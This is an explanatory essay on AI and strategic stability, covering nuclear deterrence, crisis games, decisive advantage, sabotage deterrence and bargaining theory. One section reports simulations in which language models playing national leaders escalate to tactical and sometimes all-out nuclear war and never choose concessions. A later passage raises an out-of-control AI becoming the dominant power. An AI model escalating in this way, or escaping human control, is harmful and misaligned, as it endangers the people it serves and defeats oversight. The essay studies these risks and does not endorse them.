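Analysts disagree about whether AI will make it possible to find and destroy nearly every weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides. Drones could constantly watch missile trucks, and software could combine data from many sensors fast enough to target them as they moved. Seabed sensors could spot submarines passing through narrow waters, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might destroy command centers before anyone could respond.

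*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that a lead in AI could let one state disarm another's nuclear forces. A disarming strike has to keep the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos within minutes, and intercept any missiles that survive. Pimpale thinks the main obstacle has been cost. By the mid-2030s, AI that does most of the engineering could make such projects about ten times cheaper. Radar satellites could look for the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites could find submarines down to about 200 meters, and underwater drones could then follow them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down the surviving missiles.

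This argument needs one side to have a large lead in AI, as Pimpale says. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the retaliating side can always afford to add more missiles than its enemy can stop. If only the attacker has AI that cuts costs tenfold, its interceptor drops to $1 million, the same price as a missile. A further tenfold cut, to $100,000, would reverse the advantage. But if both sides' costs fall tenfold, the missile costs $100,000 and the interceptor $1 million, so the ratio stays the same. The same figures therefore favor a stalemate between equals, at least in missile defense.

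Others doubt that even the leading side could find all of its rival's weapons. Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons are old, simple devices, and that nobody can hack a warhead that isn't on a network. Submarines are hard to hear because churning seawater scrambles the sound of their engines. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that AI will help hiders as much as seekers. Underwater drones could imitate submarines, and false images could corrupt an enemy's satellite feeds. Edward Geist, whose work Lonergan discusses, expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine" that protects deterrence by making deception easier.

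Decoys can be very effective. Suppose a state hides ten submarines among 90 drones that look the same to a sensor, and an attacker can sink any 50 of the 100. Even if the attacker has located all 100, its chance of sinking all ten submarines is less than one in 1,000, so it can't strike safely. A sensor that could tell the submarines from the drones would bring the danger back.

So equal skill at hunting and hiding may leave second-strike forces about as safe as they are now if both sides can act on their skill equally fast, but they may not be able to. An attacker can improve its tracking software in weeks, while the first submarine of America's new Columbia class began construction in 2020 and won't be finished until 2031, according to Generous and colleagues. Decoys and new patrol routes take less time than a new hull. But the hiding side still has a problem like the hospital's with patches,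 and the attacker needs to be ahead only on the day it strikes.

An attacker would also have to know that it was ahead. According to the Modern War Institute's essay, leads in this contest will probably be short and hard to judge, which should discourage gambling on them. Countries with small arsenals are more vulnerable. A country with 20 weapons instead of 100, and a 99 percent chance of losing each, would have only an 18 percent chance of keeping any.

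In an 80,000 Hours interview about their *Foreign Affairs* article, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argue that AI can't give any country total dominance while its rivals keep a secure second strike. Horowitz argues that a state's confidence in its second strike also matters. A state that doubts its submarines may prepare to launch on warning or let AI judge whether an attack is under way, while one that trusts them has little reason to involve software in its nuclear decisions.

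That judgment would be hard to automate, because there is no record of real nuclear attacks to train a system on. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly reported a malfunction. Horowitz fears that an officer who had learned to trust a usually reliable AI would be less likely to do the same.

### Striking out of fear

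Schelling illustrated another danger with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both may want the burglar simply to leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and knowing that the other is thinking the same thing makes him more likely to. Strategists call a crisis like this unstable.

The table gives the payoff to either of two identical states, each of which could destroy many of the other's weapons by striking first.

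| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −100 |
| Strike | −20 | −60 |

Both states like peace best, so both will wait if each expects the other to, but both will strike if each expects a strike, because losing 60 is better than losing 100. If its rival strikes with probability *q*, a state loses 100*q* on average by waiting and 20 + 40*q* by striking, so striking is better whenever *q* is above one third.

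Suppose a state's warning system reports that the rival is about to launch, and the state's leaders think there is a 25 percent chance the report is true. That isn't enough to justify a strike. But the leaders know the rival can see them putting their forces on alert. If there is a 15 percent chance that a rival with no plans to attack would now strike out of fear, the total chance of an attack is 25 percent plus 15 percent of the remaining 75, or about 36 percent. That is enough to justify a strike, so the leaders launch one, even though neither side wanted a war or made an error of reasoning.

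Weapons that can survive a first strike change this more than good intentions do. Suppose both sides have them, so that a state loses 90 instead of 20 by striking a rival that waits, and each side loses 95 if both strike. A state then does better by striking only if it is about 95 percent sure that its rival will strike. Both sides would wait after the same frightening report.

AI could calm a crisis or make it worse. If better analysis of the warning lowered the estimated chance that it was true from 25 to 10 percent, the total in the example would fall to about 24 percent and the leaders would wait. If AI sped up the fighting so much that there was no time to check the warning, the leaders would have to act on the first estimate. Horowitz recommends agreements that reduce misunderstanding, like a Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, and cites the American and Chinese commitment of November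 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Nobody has evidence of how AI systems would behave in a real nuclear crisis, but researchers have put them in simulated ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

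On every turn, both players moved at the same time, each announcing an intention and secretly choosing an action that didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. A player that built up a large enough lead in territory won outright.

One state had 1,944 warheads and a conventional strength rating of 85 out of 100, and the other had 347 warheads and a rating of 95. So even when a model played itself, the two sides were equal in skill but not in military strength.

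At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that targets cities. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the positions held before the crisis, which made up 6.9 percent of choices.

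Threats mostly failed to deter. After 268 actions at the nuclear level, the opponent scaled back on its next turn only 25 percent of the time. In a narrower count in the paper's appendix, the opponent scaled back in four of 28 cases of actual nuclear use, or 14 percent.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to all-out war. The critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* makes this point in its title.

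The three games between copies of the same model ended differently. Claude against Claude reached the nuclear level by turn four and was over by turn seven. Gemini against Gemini reached it on the first turn and finished on the ninth. GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 lasted all 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signaling, and the final balance was 0.48 points, when a knockout needed five. Only this last game looks like a stalemate, and it happened because both copies held back. GPT-5.2 was less restrained in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline.

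The side that the rules made the aggressor won ten of the 18 games between different models. If both sides had an equal chance of winning each game, the aggressor would win at least ten about 41 percent of the time, so this result is no real evidence that the aggressor has an advantage.

### What the games can show

The rules reward escalation, because whoever takes the more aggressive action on a turn gains territory. A strong enough strike also ends the game immediately, so the victim can retaliate only if it happened to strike on the same turn. This largely removes second-strike capability, the main basis of nuclear deterrence, so threats of retaliation probably deterred little.

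The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that hesitating meant annihilation. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, in that scenario.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tested whether the game or the model caused escalation. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute and let them set their own goals. The players found ways out of the crisis, and did so again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could make any move instead of choosing from a menu, so they don't claim to know which difference from Payne's games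 mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, accept that such games reveal something about language models, but not about how human leaders would act. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. Much published writing on nuclear strategy concerns threats and resolve, and far less concerns backing down or living with defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence requires it.

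The results may not be stable either. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed what models decided. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same crisis in different languages, and some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes another simulation, in which decisive victories were rare and the usual results were stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage.

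Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. His findings are still a reason not to assume that two AI advisers of equal ability would steer their governments toward a standoff, because the same model either settled into a standoff or used nuclear weapons depending on whether the game had a deadline.

League and Dawson propose an experiment that could separate the explanations. It would run one model through one scenario a few hundred times, changing only whether the players choose their own goals and whether they pick from a menu. To study stalemate, researchers could also give both sides identical forces and vary how many weapons survive a first strike. If the players held back when retaliation was certain and attacked when it wasn't, deterrence theory would describe them fairly well. If they attacked either way, a secure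 arsenal might not be enough to deter two such players.

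## Decisive advantage from a small lead

Deterrence lasts only while each side can still hurt the other, and two states that can do so today may not be able to in three years. The last premise of the stalemate argument is that the two sides stay evenly matched for as long as they compete. Many people who work on AI doubt this because they think a developer only a few months ahead at the right moment could gain a permanent lead over everyone else.

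### How large a lead is decisive?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it means enough technological and other advantages for one actor to achieve "complete world domination". Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a newer definition, in which the leader can get the outcomes it prefers through every kind of power and keep doing so indefinitely. They add that the leader must first reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to an acceptable level, and they are far from sure that any leader can do this.

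Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, says a state has a "decisive advantage" if it would almost certainly beat any rival, whatever the cost, and an "overwhelming" one only if the cost would be negligible. A state that could certainly defeat its rival but would lose two cities in the process has a decisive advantage by Delaney's definition, but probably not by Patell and Guest's. It might well leave the rival alone in either case.

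### How a few months could matter

The argument that a small lead can become decisive has four steps.

1. AI systems take over most of the work of improving AI, so progress speeds up.
2. The developer that reaches this point first speeds up first, and a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability.
3. The leader uses the gap to design new weapons, or to hack at a level its rivals can't match.
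4. It disarms or subdues the rivals before they catch up.

Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI progress became very fast. He argues that the leader could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman systems in that time.

A lead matters more when capability grows faster. If a rival is *L* months behind and capability doubles every *T* months, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*T*) times the rival's. The table gives the ratio for a six-month lead.

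| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability, as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |

"Capability" here could be how much research a company's AI systems can do in a day. The rival then needs ten days to do what the leader does in a week if the ratio is 1.4, and about 15 months if the ratio is 64.

A lead widens when the leader speeds up while its rival is still slow. If both double their capability at the same constant rate, the ratio between them stays the same, however fast that rate is. Suppose that capability doubles every 12 months until AI can do the research itself, and every month after that. A leader six months ahead reaches that point when it is only 1.4 times as capable as its rival. The rival reaches it six months later, and by then the leader is 64 times as capable. From then on both double monthly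 and the ratio stays at 64.

A small lead can grow or shrink depending on whether research gets easier or harder as the AI improves. Suppose the first doubling in capability takes each side six months, and the rival starts six months late. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the leader is twice as capable when the rival starts and almost nine times as capable about five months later. If each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, the leader is again twice as capable when the rival starts, but only 1.4 times as capable a year later and 1.2 times as capable after three years. The six-month lead could therefore become overwhelming or trivial, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

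### Experiments and chips

The first step assumes that research speeds up about as much as the AI does. But AI research also requires training runs and experiments, which take chips and time. Suppose AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, while experiments take as long as before. If experiments originally took half of the time, research as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. A 12-month doubling time would fall to 6.6 months, and a six-month lead would give a ratio of 1.9. If experiments originally took a tenth of the time, research would go 5.3 times as fast and the lead would give a ratio of about 6.

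People who expect a runaway lead reply that AI could also remove this bottleneck by designing better chips and speeding up their production. That takes longer than writing code, because a chip factory takes years to build. Meanwhile, the leader's rivals can work on their own AI.

### Theft and imitation

Rivals can also copy what the leader finds. A state that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gets the result of the research without doing it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a five-level security scale on which only the fifth level would keep out a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three in 2025 and expected them to need far more than a few months to reach level four or five. A rival can also train its own model on answers from the leader's model, a method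 known as distillation that requires only a customer's access.

A rival can stay evenly matched with the leader by stealing its models only if it steals them often enough to keep up with the leader's progress. A rival might steal the leader's newest model every three months and make no progress in between. If the leader's capability doubles once a year, the rival never falls behind by more than a factor of 1.2. If the leader's capability doubles every month, the rival falls behind by a factor of 8 before each theft.

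A thief also needs chips to run the models it steals. Delaney notes that China's chip shortage might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run one copy for every ten the leader runs.

### Turning software into weapons

A better model still has to be turned into weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. They doubt that AI will soon speed up manufacturing enough for a quick victory.

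Suppose each side can build 100,000 drones a month once it has the design, and the leader starts six months earlier. After a year the leader has 1.2 million drones and the rival 600,000, a ratio of 2. The ratio falls to 1.3 after two years and 1.1 after five. The leader stays 600,000 drones ahead, but that matters less as both stockpiles grow. Steady production therefore shrinks a relative lead that might otherwise have grown without limit, unless AI makes the factories multiply. If output doubled every three months on both sides, the leader would keep a fourfold advantage.

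The United States had a similar problem after 1945. It was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it had only nine bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet Union still tightened its control over Eastern Europe.

### Neutralizing a nuclear rival

Surviving nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to the fourth step. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a large lead in AI wouldn't remove it. A disarming strike has to work perfectly the first time, and the leading state can't test it beforehand. Even a flawless missile shield wouldn't be enough, because warheads don't have to arrive on missiles. Smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, so Fearon sees no reason why a desperate state couldn't smuggle in small nuclear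 devices.

These countermeasures take time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, illustrates this with a hypothetical in which the United States fielded a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. Both sides would have been tempted to strike. In reality, progress was slow enough for each to protect its weapons before the other could destroy them. If AI compressed decades of military research into a year, the rival might know what to build but not have time to build it.

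A smuggled device needs no new technology, so a state can prepare one long before it knows what the leader will invent. The more a state's deterrent relies on weapons it can improvise, the less a rival's rapid technological advance threatens that deterrent.

A state that rushes to extend its lead also has to keep control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the faster AI improves itself, the more likely its makers are to lose control of it, in which case no state holds a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that an AI beyond human control might become the dominant power itself. Neither state would then have won, even though one had pulled ahead as the argument predicts.

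### How big the leads are now

In 2026, the top companies are months apart. On hacking tests, Epoch AI put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about four months ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By November, the two companies' newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied on Epoch AI's general index. Anthropic's model scored 17 points higher when Epoch AI's staff graded both by hand on real tasks, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

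The best Chinese models that anyone can download are some months behind the best American ones. American labs also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap may be wider than it looks.

More chips haven't yet produced a lasting lead in AI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. The gap in model capabilities still didn't last, partly because better methods let developers do more with each chip. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that had cost far less to develop than rival American models.

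But these leads come from a period when people did most of the research, so they don't show whether a lead would last once AI did it. So it matters whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this are arguably visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on coding agents. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

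That is a very fast rise, but leading a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily make research much faster overall. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Even at that pace, a six-month lead would give a ratio of 1.6 instead of 1.4.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company credited one new model's unusually strong results to more computing power and investment. In November, however, the lab's chief said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

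Epoch AI tested research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. On this evidence, AI is much better at carrying out research than at finding new ideas, and a runaway lead probably requires both. But if Anthropic's 26 percent keeps rising at close to its recent rate, this assessment could change a lot within a year.

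### Forcing a stalemate by sabotage

If a lead can become decisive, rivals have a reason to stop the leader before it does. This is the reasoning behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that sabotage would start with hacking and could escalate to bombing data centers, and that states that expect this won't try to dominate. On this view, the sides stay evenly matched because each would sabotage a rival that pulled ahead.

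Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, emphasize that this differs from nuclear deterrence. The saboteur acts before the rival's AI is ready instead of retaliating afterward, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The threat can also work if nobody finds out who carried out the sabotage, because the project is wrecked either way. They compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

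Delaney splits the prediction into three claims, taking China as the state that falls behind.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in every strategically important field.
2. If so, China will sabotage American AI development badly enough to delay it by at least six months.
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

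Delaney gives the first claim a probability of about 70 percent and each of the other two about 60 percent, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent, although each claim is more likely than not. Even at 80 percent each, the chance of all three would be only 51 percent.

Some doubts about MAIM concern what China would believe. Delaney thinks influential people there are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might also expect to catch up quickly, which would give it little reason to attack. The case for sabotage is weaker when the American lead looks small, so MAIM would matter most once a lead had begun to grow.

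A six-month delay would cancel a six-month lead. But the American project would still have its researchers and methods, and might start again in a hardened underground site. China would then have to strike again, probably harder.

### Is the threat enough?

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, in a critique that Hendrycks and Khoja answer, point out that a state loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or has it sabotaged. A racing state may therefore have little to fear from the threat of sabotage.

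Suppose winning the race is worth 100, sabotage has an 80 percent chance of succeeding, and a state gets nothing if it stops racing or is successfully sabotaged. Racing is then worth 20 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the state races. To deter it, successful sabotage would have to cause more than 25 in harm beyond the loss of the program, for example through wrecked data centers or the danger of war.

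Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. This weakens the incentive to race but may not remove it. If protection cost 30 and cut the chance of successful sabotage to 50 percent, racing would still be worth 20. They also argue that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race, because it can push a state toward less dangerous methods, and a state that ignores every warning reveals its intentions to its rivals.

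MAIM also depends on both sides remaining easy to sabotage. Delaney notes that someone who favors MAIM should want data centers in remote places and should not want the highest level of security for AI projects. But a project that a rival state can sabotage is probably open to theft by others too.

### Seeing the threat in time

A state can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance only if it notices the bid. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why it might not. Chips and data centers are visible but better algorithms are not, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it. Research is spread over many labs and sites. Spying to monitor a rival also looks the same as spying to steal from it, so it may raise tensions.

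A state that misses the signs of a bid for dominance may lose everything, and one that sees them where there are none may attack a cloud-computing project. Suppose there is a real bid in 5 percent of cases, and a state's analysts catch 90 percent of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the cases where there is no bid. After an alarm, the chance of a real bid is then about 32 percent. If missing a real bid would do 100 units of harm and sabotage would do 20, attacking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 20 percent. A rational state would therefore attack after an alarm, even though the alarm is probably false.

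Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, and they propose ways to improve visibility, such as verifying chip locations and using AI to help inspect data centers. But a threat of sabotage gives the state being watched a new reason to hide its progress. Inspections would therefore have to start early, before either side had much to hide.

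### Where is the line?

Delaney and others object that AI has no equivalent of a nuclear launch, a single event that everyone recognizes. A state could enlarge its training runs a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", the stage at which AI does AI research fully autonomously.

Anthropic's figures show why that line is hard to use. The share of research led by its AI rises gradually, and humans still supervise the work. A rival would have to decide whether to worry at 50 percent or at 90, relying on the company's own estimate. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the last stretch could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja respond by citing projections of months to years, and suggest that states could agree on earlier lines if the last stretch proves too short.

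Their more general reply is that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Small acts of sabotage can also warn rivals of a state's limits. This argument seems right when rivals have years to learn each other's limits, but it is less convincing if the whole contest lasts a few months, because warnings take time to send and interpret.

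The United States has no such policy yet. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, ranks a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI tenth in importance. It recommends a detailed policy that stays mostly secret and a public version that is deliberately vaguer. The policy would threaten those who attack American AI projects, so it would aim to deter the kind of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

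### A standoff with an expiry date

Even if MAIM worked, it would probably hold only for a while. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it works by threatening large clusters of chips, while algorithms and chips keep improving elsewhere. Suppose sabotage keeps every project to a hundredth of the size it would otherwise be. If better methods and chips let developers do three times as much each year with a project of the same size, then in a little over four years these small projects could do what a full-sized one can do today, at sites that are much easier to hide.

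Hendrycks and Khoja mostly accept this. They want MAIM to last "some years", until states can switch to an arrangement they can verify. The disagreement is over whether the threat of sabotage would make rivals more willing to accept inspections, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope, or would push AI projects underground.

### Why it may pay to move first

Other authors expect a race to end with both sides rushing. According to an essay from the Lowy Institute, the prospect of a winner who takes everything turns "a stalemate into a sprint".

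David Tan worked out the reasoning in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Suppose Ann and Bob can each release an unsafe AI. The first release has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each of them loses 1,000, and otherwise gives the person who made it a prize of 100. If neither releases an AI, both get 0. But if Ann is sure that Bob is about to release his, she loses 300 on average by waiting and 230 by releasing hers first. She therefore releases hers first, although both would be better off if neither did.

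If the catastrophe were ten times worse, Ann would lose 3,000 by waiting and 2,930 by moving first. She would still be 70 better off moving first, because the risk of catastrophe is the same either way. Tan calls the range of situations where this happens the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because releasing the AI is then not worth the risk in more cases, but the pressure to release it is no weaker. Tan also expects that a smaller disaster along the way wouldn't stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

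The remedies in his model change the prize or the liability. If the two sides shared the prize equally, Ann would gain nothing by being first. If whoever released an unsafe AI had to pay for the damage, her risk would depend on whether she was the one who released it. A follow-up, *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), notes that such remedies need an authority that can impose them, and no government has power over both states. It proposes a voluntary fund, financed by the gains of the race, to speed up safety research until releasing the AI was worth the risk.

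Tan's example depends on Ann being sure about Bob. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge that assumption with a payoff table. If neither state races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

They conclude that racing is no longer the best response to every choice the rival could make. By these numbers, however, racing never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so a state that took its rival's choice as fixed would still have reason to race. Their argument depends on the further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival holds back 90 percent of the time if the first state holds back, and 30 percent of the time if the first state races. Holding back is then worth 2.7 on average and racing only 1.6.

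Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states care most about survival, then a rival that sees itself losing the race has a strong reason to start a war. A state that is more confident of this advantage should therefore expect the race to be more dangerous.

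American leaders have mostly spoken as if the race were already on. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that in the same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models and for democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Rendall and colleagues see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the first number in the example may still be high, meaning that the rival would probably hold back if the other side did.

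## Negotiation between equally skilled agents

Two rivals who avoid fighting still have to decide who gets what. If both would lose something by fighting, perfectly competent rivals should settle, like the two firms that did better by splitting a contract than by going to court. Capable rivals sometimes fight or walk away anyway, for reasons that more skill wouldn't remove.

### Why both sides should prefer a deal

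Suppose Ann and Bob lead two states that claim the same territory, which is worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 20, so going to war is worth 30 to each on average. Both therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such settlements exist for rational states under very broad conditions.

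The range of deals is 40 wide, which is the combined cost of the war, and it would be just as wide if the sides were unequal. If Ann had a 70 percent chance of winning, war would be worth 50 to her and 10 to Bob, and both would prefer any split that gave her between 50 and 90. Relative strength affects who gets more, but the cost of fighting makes a deal possible. If machines replaced soldiers and cut each side's cost to 5, an evenly matched Ann and Bob could agree only on splits that gave each between 45 and 55.

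Suppose the war again costs each side 20, but Ann and Bob each believe they have a 75 percent chance of winning. Each expects 55 from a war and won't accept less. Together they demand 110, but there is only 100 to share. At this cost, a deal exists as long as their estimates add up to no more than 140 percent. If war cost each side 5, the limit would be 110 percent, and they would fight even if each estimated their chance at 56 percent.

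Two perfect reasoners with the same evidence should agree on each side's odds of winning, so their estimates of their own chances would add up to 100 percent. If the estimates add up to more, someone has made a mistake or they have different evidence. Fearon argues that essentially two things can keep rational leaders from finding a deal. They may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to make a promise that the other side believes.

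### Secrets and bluffing

Suppose the odds are even and Ann knows that war would cost her 20, but not what it would cost Bob. If it would cost him 20, he will accept 30, but if it would cost him only 5, he will refuse anything below 45. Ann can offer him 45, which he will accept either way, and keep 55. Or she can offer 30. She then keeps 70 if he accepts, and if he refuses they go to war, which is worth 30 to her. If she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that war would cost Bob 20, the low offer is worth 62 to her on average. This is more than 55, so she makes the low offer despite a one-in-five risk of war.

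Bob can't remove that risk by announcing that war would cost him only 5, because he would say so whether or not it was true. A more skilled Ann would make the same offer unless she could find out his real costs. The problem remains even if both governments take advice from copies of the same AI model, as long as each copy has seen only its own government's files.

Bob could convince Ann that his costs are low by doing something that only a state with low costs would do, such as holding out through months of fighting. As in the war of attrition, the fighting uses up some of what a deal would have saved. Because fighting can reveal private information, a war caused by that information should end once both sides know it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, therefore argues that private information often explains long wars poorly.

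### Promises that one side would break

A commitment problem arises when a deal would suit both sides but one can't trust the other to keep it. Suppose the territory yields 10 a year for ten years, so it is still worth 100, and war this year is still worth 30 to Ann. But Bob is about to get a new weapon that would make him certain to win from next year on, at a cost of only 5.

Ann and Bob could agree to share the income evenly, which would give each of them 50. But next year Bob could take the remaining 90 by force at a cost of 5, so he will insist on at least 85 of it and leave Ann no more than 5. This year he can give her at most the full 10. Peace is therefore worth at most 15 to Ann, which is less than she expects from attacking now, so she attacks. If Bob has enough savings, he could prevent the war by paying her another 20 today.

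Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that preventive war can occur even if neither state has bad intentions today. The rising state would like to promise restraint, but both know the promise would be worthless once that state was dominant.

A smaller shift in power is less dangerous. If the new weapon lowered Ann's chance of winning only from 50 to 45 percent, a war next year would still be worth 20.5 to her. Bob could then keep the peace by giving her this year's 10, because the total of 30.5 is slightly more than the 30 she expects from fighting now. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war that scholars had treated separately. If AI makes such shifts faster, two states with equally good AI today could have more reason to fight than two states whose strength changes slowly.

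Some prizes, such as a throne or control of a company, can't be divided. Ann and Bob could toss a coin for one. The toss would be worth 50 to each on average, compared with 30 for a war. But once the coin has landed, the loser gets nothing by keeping the agreement and 30 on average by fighting. Powell therefore argues that indivisible prizes are another commitment problem. The winner could solve it by paying the loser slightly more than 30.

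### How equals divide the gains

Fearon's model shows that there is a range of deals but doesn't say which one the two sides will choose. The economist Ariel Rubinstein gave the best-known answer. Ann and Bob divide $100 by taking turns to make offers, and each round of delay makes the money worth 10 percent less to both of them. Write *x* for what the person making the offer can get. If Bob refuses Ann's offer, he makes the next one and gets *x* a round later, which is worth 0.9*x* to him now. Ann has to offer him that much and can keep the rest, so

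*x* = 100 − 0.9*x*,

which gives about $52.60. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, proved that this is the only result possible if neither side believes threats that the other wouldn't carry out. Ann makes the offer and Bob accepts it at once.

Ann's small advantage comes entirely from going first, and it shrinks when delay costs less. If each round took only 1 percent off the value of the money, she would get about $50.25. Differences in patience matter much more. If delay still cost Ann 10 percent a round but cost Bob 60 percent, she would get almost $94.

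In another version of the model, each round costs each player a fixed sum. If a round costs Ann $1 and Bob $2, she gets the whole $100 when she makes the first offer and $99 when he does. Two perfectly skilled negotiators can therefore reach a settlement that gives one of them all or nearly all of the money.

The result also depends on the rules. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) lets both players publicly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. In a long negotiation with very low commitment costs, the advantage passes to the responder, and Ann would get about $47.40 instead of $52.60.

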